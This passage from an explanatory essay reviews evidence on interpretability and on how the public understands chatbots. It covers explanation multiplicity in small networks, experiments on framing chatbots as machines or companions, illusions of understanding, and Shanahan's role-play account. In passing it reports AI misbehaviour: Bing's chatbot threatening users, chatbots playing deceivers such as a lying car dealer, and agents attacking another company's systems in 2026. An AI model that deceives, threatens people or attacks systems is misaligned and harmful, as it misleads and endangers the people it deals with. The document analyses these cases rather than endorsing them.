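They then increased the size of the hidden layers from two units each to five, and the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

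Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations with each added gate, up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number of explanations did not clearly change between four and six gates. Adding noise to the training examples reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all the circuits in the whole network, but they could list those in its last few layers, and 3,209 of them worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

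### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular units. Researchers who study larger models often allow more flexible mappings, because a model may spread one piece of information over many units. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm, and the match passes the test of copying activations from one run to another.

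They showed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A random model can't do this, yet with a sufficiently flexible mapping it matched an algorithm for the task with a score of 100%. The match came from the mapping rather than the model, much as a long enough codebook could turn any string of letters into any message.

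One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as directions in activation space, but the result then depends on the assumption that the model stores its information that way. The circular representation of days of the week shows that a single direction isn't always enough, and nobody knows in advance how flexible the mappings must be for a given model.

### What changes when the analyst does

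Researchers who agree on a method still have to choose its settings, such as how to switch off a component and how to measure the effect. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much these choices matter, using GPT-2 small and the same task about Mary and John. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write a different one.

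Mahale varied seven choices, using only options other researchers had published, and turned each resulting circuit into a short standard statement about where in the model the behaviour comes from and how widely it is spread. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour comes mainly from the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it comes from the late layers.

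Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The most important layers were mostly early in large circuits and late in small ones, so an analyst's choice of size partly determined the answer. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most. That figure is fairer than the headline one, but still high for an official filing. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, would reduce the overall disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

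At a fixed size, the circuits agreed with one another more often than random circuits did, so they were not meaningless. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, and has already published the criteria for success.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers don't mind having several explanations as long as they are useful. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. They posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Critics of one popular interpretability method objected that its interventions can activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use. Its defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. Someone who only wants to correct a behaviour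 can reasonably accept this reply.

This reply is weaker when the explanation is supposed to establish how a decision was made. A company that is free to choose among thousands of valid explanations can choose the most flattering. Rival explanations may also be equally useful only because nobody has tested them on an input that would distinguish them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so explanations of an XOR network can differ little in what they predict. The clock and the pizza also both give the right answers, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by asking which sums a damaged network would get wrong.

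Stricter tests might rule out many of the rival explanations. Choosing the simplest one isn't enough, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single one out, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different algorithm for using one more unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out. In the earlier example of a network with two interchangeable units, each unit would count as a perfect circuit, although both belong to the mechanism. If researchers had to justify leaving one out, both partial explanations would be rejected. Compact proofs already impose a similar requirement, since unexplained weights lower the guarantee, but so far they work only on tiny networks.

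The third reply is that toy networks are a poor guide to large models. A network with six hidden units and one trivial task has spare capacity, whereas a language model has to use the same weights for a vast number of tasks, so there might be far fewer explanations of how it does each one. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible but say that someone has to demonstrate it. Their own results don't settle the question, because the number of explanations fell when they added tasks and rose when they added units, and language models have far more of both.

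## Why better explanations are hard to give to the public

Even if researchers settled disputes like these and agreed on a faithful explanation of a chatbot, they would still have to present it to people who already have ideas about chatbots. Those people might draw conclusions that nobody intended.

### Three videos about the same technology

Allison Chen and colleagues compared the effects of different accounts of language models in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing. About three quarters watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, and the rest watched no video. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, but had the same narrator and similar passages on how models learn from data.

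The machine video gave the usual public explanation, that a model repeatedly predicts the next word. The tool video covered uses for a chatbot and tips for writing prompts. The companion video showed the model as a robot instead of a box, and the narrator compared talking to it with "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable):

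| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the video said. But they still gave emotional capacities low ratings, so the video had not convinced most of them that chatbots have feelings.

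The machine video did not lower the ratings. The emotional ratings may have stayed the same because they were already close to the minimum, but the cognitive ratings were well above it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that "it predicts the next word" will stop people from thinking of a chatbot as a mind. Compared with watching nothing, the machine video made people feel more positive about language models and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

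In August 2025 the researchers tested whether the videos also affect how people use a chatbot. They gave 604 new participants eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, along with replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

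People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made little difference to this overall rate. They followed self-contradictory replies less often than consistent ones (62% against 85%), and the gap was wider after the machine video (57% against 87%). Half of the self-contradictory replies in this experiment were correct, so rejecting more of them would not by itself have made people more accurate. The extra caution could be useful in other settings, since a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer.

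Nine months after the first experiment, the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it didn't change how people used a chatbot. The machine video changed how people used the chatbot but not what they thought it was. Using Theta also affected beliefs. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who answered the questions with Theta before rating models gave lower cognitive ratings than those who did the ratings first. But Theta was probably wrong more often than a real chatbot would be.

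Both experiments measured the effect of a single video right after people watched it, but people hear conflicting accounts of AI for years. The machine video also left out post-training, so the results can't show how people would respond to a more accurate explanation.

### Feeling that one understands

In the first experiment, watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for people who had watched nothing. The videos led people to different conclusions, so the extra confidence doesn't mean they all got closer to the truth.

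People often overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The overconfidence was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

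Other researchers have found the same illusion in children and in people's views of political policies. Education does not remove it, since graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics in their own field.

Better explanations are hard to give partly because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*) asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler and a car. Students who saw pictures of the whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the same devices with their parts exposed rated it at 4.22. A spray bottle was the only device for which the two ratings were nearly the same.

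Chatbots seem likely to produce this confusion, because they are easy to use and users can't see any of their working parts. In the Searchlight survey, regular users were no better than anyone else at saying what a chatbot does when it answers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI could strengthen the illusion, because people may feel they know whatever they could quickly look up.

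A teacher could ask students to write down how a chatbot answers a question before explaining it to them. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion of understanding. Students who discover that they can't explain something may listen more carefully, but they still need a good explanation.

### Detail that explains nothing

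People are also poor at judging explanations, as Weisberg, Keil and colleagues showed in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described 18 psychological findings, with good and bad explanations of them. The good explanations gave a reason, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Some of each kind also included irrelevant brain science.

One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which doesn't say why they overestimate. A second version first said that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, then repeated the bad explanation. The extra sentence about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and neuroscience students, but not to experts.

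*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people. Again, irrelevant brain science raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. More worryingly, on a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Even some academics in neuroscience and related fields gave high marks to explanations that merely repeated the result. The paper also cites a review of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings.

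Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little evidence that brain images are especially persuasive. Readers' existing beliefs also matter. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) gave people an article about a brain study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and criticised the same study when it didn't.

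A similar non-explanation of a chatbot would be "It writes fluently because its transformer architecture uses billions of parameters to produce fluent text." This is as circular as "It writes fluently because it is good at producing fluent text," but it sounds more informative. The neuroscience experiments don't prove that readers would be misled by it, but Väth and colleagues cite a study that found a similar preference, across several sciences, for explanations that add irrelevant information from a more basic science.

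Readers may also find a good explanation less satisfying than a worse one. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people tend to prefer explanations that are longer, involve more causes or include a label that explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, want explanations to be simple and to have no parts that could be swapped for others.

### Explanations that go out of date

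An explanation can also become wrong after people have learned it. In 2023, Chiang judged chatbots by GPT-3's arithmetic, and a reader who still does so is badly misinformed. The machine video was already out of date, though less so, when participants watched it. Its narrator said that modern models need hundreds of gigabytes of text, "if not more", but the 15 trillion tokens that Morris and colleagues mention would take up about 60,000 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

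Few people will ever use that number, so the error does little harm. It matters more that many language models now also work as agents, which means software treats some of their output as commands rather than as text for a person to read. For example, a model might write a request to search a database. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or an answer.

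Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to American databases of biological research. It still produced one token at a time, but it scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

Someone who learned in 2020 that a language model continues a piece of text would still be right about each step an agent takes, but poorly prepared for an agent that sends emails, or for one that attacks another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Claims about what models cannot do have gone out of date fastest. The claim that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it has lasted better, because it describes how developers run the model rather than what the model can do. Writers could reduce the problem by dating a public explanation and stating which kind of system it describes.

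### What companies and journalists prefer

Companies and investors have reasons to prefer some explanations whether or not they are accurate. Replika advertises its chatbot as "The AI companion who cares". A company facing a copyright claim benefits from saying that its models do not store copyrighted works, and an investor who opposes regulation benefits from saying that researchers have solved the black-box problem.

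Journalists need to interest readers, and they may switch between accounts in the same article. A New York Times article of December 2024 called language models "prediction machines", but also reported that Claude's fans "rave about his sensitivity and wit". Allison Chen and colleagues took examples of both the machine and companion framings from this article.

Lin cites a more systematic study, in which Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured human-like language in research papers and news stories. They took sentences about a technology, hid the words that named it, and had a language model guess what was missing. The score for a sentence is

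log(probability of a human pronoun such as "she" / probability of a non-human one such as "it")

Suppose, using invented figures, that the guesses for "The model understands the question" give human pronouns a probability of 0.6 and "it" a probability of 0.1. The score is then log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. For "The model has 12 layers", probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4 would give a score of about −3. A positive score means the sentence describes the technology more like a person than a thing.

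Cheng and colleagues found that language describing technology as human-like has become more common in research papers, and that news headlines use more of it than the papers they report on. Lin also cites research showing that after ChatGPT's release, the media presented AI more often as dangerous and as human-like.

These studies show how people write about AI but not why. One innocent reason, according to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), is that prose without words like "knows" and "thinks" is often clumsy and hard to follow. Human-like metaphors also appear in guidance from UNESCO, which doesn't sell chatbots, so writers may make a model sound like a person even without a commercial motive.

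### Whether to publish at all

Some researchers worry that a good explanation of how models work would help people build more powerful ones. In 2023 Nate Soares, who supports interpretability research, argued that researchers should keep private any findings that could significantly advance what AI can do. Soares expects AI to become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it, and faster development leaves less time for safety work.

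Findings of this kind sometimes help developers. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues later used tasks based on this behaviour to design a new kind of layer for language models. The theory that lets developers find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one also makes training cheaper.

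Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan also discussed the question in 2023 and concluded that no general rule would work. They recommended weighing how much a finding would help with safety against how much it would advance capabilities. Researchers could show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

Supporters of openness usually reply that interpretability has made little difference to the speed of AI progress, which has come mainly from more computing power, more data and better engineering. That is a reasonable reading of the past, but it is less reassuring about the situation Soares had in mind, in which researchers come to understand models much better.

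Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from correcting mistakes. Stander and colleagues challenged the first explanation of the shuffle networks, and Wu and colleagues then revised both accounts. They could do this because the earlier teams had published their work. Many interpretability researchers work for companies that build leading models. If these researchers kept their findings private, their employers could still use the results, but independent researchers could not check them.

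The dilemma over whether to publish is less serious for public explanations than for technical ones. Telling people that a chatbot may misdescribe its own reasoning doesn't help anyone build a better chatbot. But if the evidence stays private, the public has to take the explanation on trust, often from a company with an interest in it.

### Lin's four distinctions

Some researchers have already proposed replacements for the popular explanations. Lin offers a "minimal working model" built on four distinctions. The mistakes in this table are illustrations of what happens when people miss them:

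| Distinction | A mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Training objective and finished product | "It was trained to predict words, so it can't look anything up" |
| What a model has learned and one sample of its output | "This answer is bland, so the model can write only bland answers" |
| Information in the weights, in the current input and in stored records | "It remembered my job, so it must have retrained on our chat" |
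| Competence at a task and agency | "It wrote a kind reply, so it cares about me" |

Lin uses these distinctions to explain what is wrong with six beliefs about models: that they only predict tokens, that they produce the average of the internet, that they just memorise, that they remember everything or nothing about a user, that post-training is a removable filter, and that models either think like humans or understand nothing.

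Lin then applies the scheme to academic publishers' rules on AI, including SAGE's. SAGE warns that some models "might only have been trained on data up to a specific year", which could make their knowledge incomplete. Lin objects that a product may also search for current information. But SAGE wrote only that some models "might" have this limit, and its warning is true of a model without search. SAGE also warns that models could reproduce chunks of existing text without citation. Lin thinks this encourages people to see a model as a lookup table and distracts them from uncredited paraphrase, but the experiments on extracting books show that the risk is real.

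Lin's objection to SAGE's claim that models cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking" is stronger. A policy for authors doesn't need a theory of cognition, and Lin would ask instead which creative or critical tasks a system can do and how reliably.

An author reading SAGE's policy mainly needs to know whether to check a chatbot's work. The warnings about dates and copying correctly indicate that they should, so the warnings are acceptable by the standard for harmless simplifications. Better wording also might not change what authors do. Lin cites a study in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but AI-assisted writing was no less common in those journals than in the others.

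Lin's model works best as an explanation of products, and some of its claims are easy to test. For example, if a chatbot remembers a user's job because of a stored note, deleting the note and starting a new conversation should make it forget. The model also draws attention to how people work with AI. In a 2024 trial of diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their assessments. Doctors who worked this way were 82–85% accurate, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

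But the four distinctions don't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Lin calls language models "high-capacity simulators of discourse and task performance", a description that would fit almost any learned algorithm. Lin also states that language models have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness. That is a strong claim about cognition, much like the one Lin criticises in SAGE's policy. It is also hard to reconcile with Lin's conclusion that the framework doesn't settle whether models understand or have agency.

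Lin's paper reports no test on readers. Its distinctions could be very useful to someone writing a policy or evaluating a product, but four distinctions and six misconceptions are a lot for a newspaper reader to remember.

### A chatbot as an improvising actor

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot more simply, as playing a role. Before the user types anything, the developers give the model something like the opening of a play, with a helpful assistant as one of the characters. The model continues the text by writing what such an assistant would probably say. The user's messages also become part of the play and can lead the model to play a different role.

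In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened users and said it was in love with one. According to the role-play account, the conversation had led the chatbot to play a rejected lover or a rogue AI, since its training text contained many of both, and it was not revealing real feelings.

Shanahan and colleagues think a model is less like an actor who has learned one part in advance than an improviser who keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the scene goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot, unlike a person, may never choose an object and only give answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is alive, smaller than a cat and able to jump. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot might name a frog the first time and a grasshopper the second.

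They use the same method to distinguish three kinds of falsehood:

| What the chatbot is doing | What happens when the user tries again |
|---|---|
| Making something up | The answers vary widely |
| Playing an honest character with wrong information | The answers stay much the same |
| Playing a deceiver | The answers may stay the same for one listener, but change with what the listener knows |

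A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might consistently name France, the previous winner, as the current champion. A model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about either the car's age or its mileage, depending on which one the buyer didn't know. One person could expose the dealer by playing both kinds of buyer in separate conversations.

This part of the account is much better than a slogan because its predictions could turn out to be wrong. The general claim is too easy to vary, because one can always describe a character who would have done whatever a chatbot does. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents these characters internally, so their account describes and predicts behaviour but doesn't identify a learned algorithm.

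The picture that Shanahan and colleagues give is also dated. They wrote about models that had only been pretrained, and they say it is unclear how well the picture fits a model after further training. They add that a chatbot could choose an object in twenty questions by recording it in hidden notes, and many models now write out reasoning before they reply. The rhyming experiments show that a model can settle on a word before writing it, even without notes. Researchers would have to test whether a particular model does this in twenty questions.

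The word "role-play" could mislead people in two ways. It may sound harmless, but Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to a bank account can lose someone real money while playing a part. Comparing a model to an actor could also make it seem more human, because actors have minds apart from the parts they play. Shanahan and colleagues intend the opposite, writing that there is "no-one at home", but the metaphor can't establish that.

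Their paper, like Lin's, reports no test on readers. Researchers could make a video of each account and add both to Allison Chen and colleagues' experiment. Besides asking viewers what they believe, the researchers could ask them to predict what a chatbot will do in situations the videos don't mention, then run the chatbot and count the correct predictions. This would show whether an explanation helps people understand a chatbot or only makes them feel that they do. Borowski and colleagues tested pictures of a network's units in a similar way.
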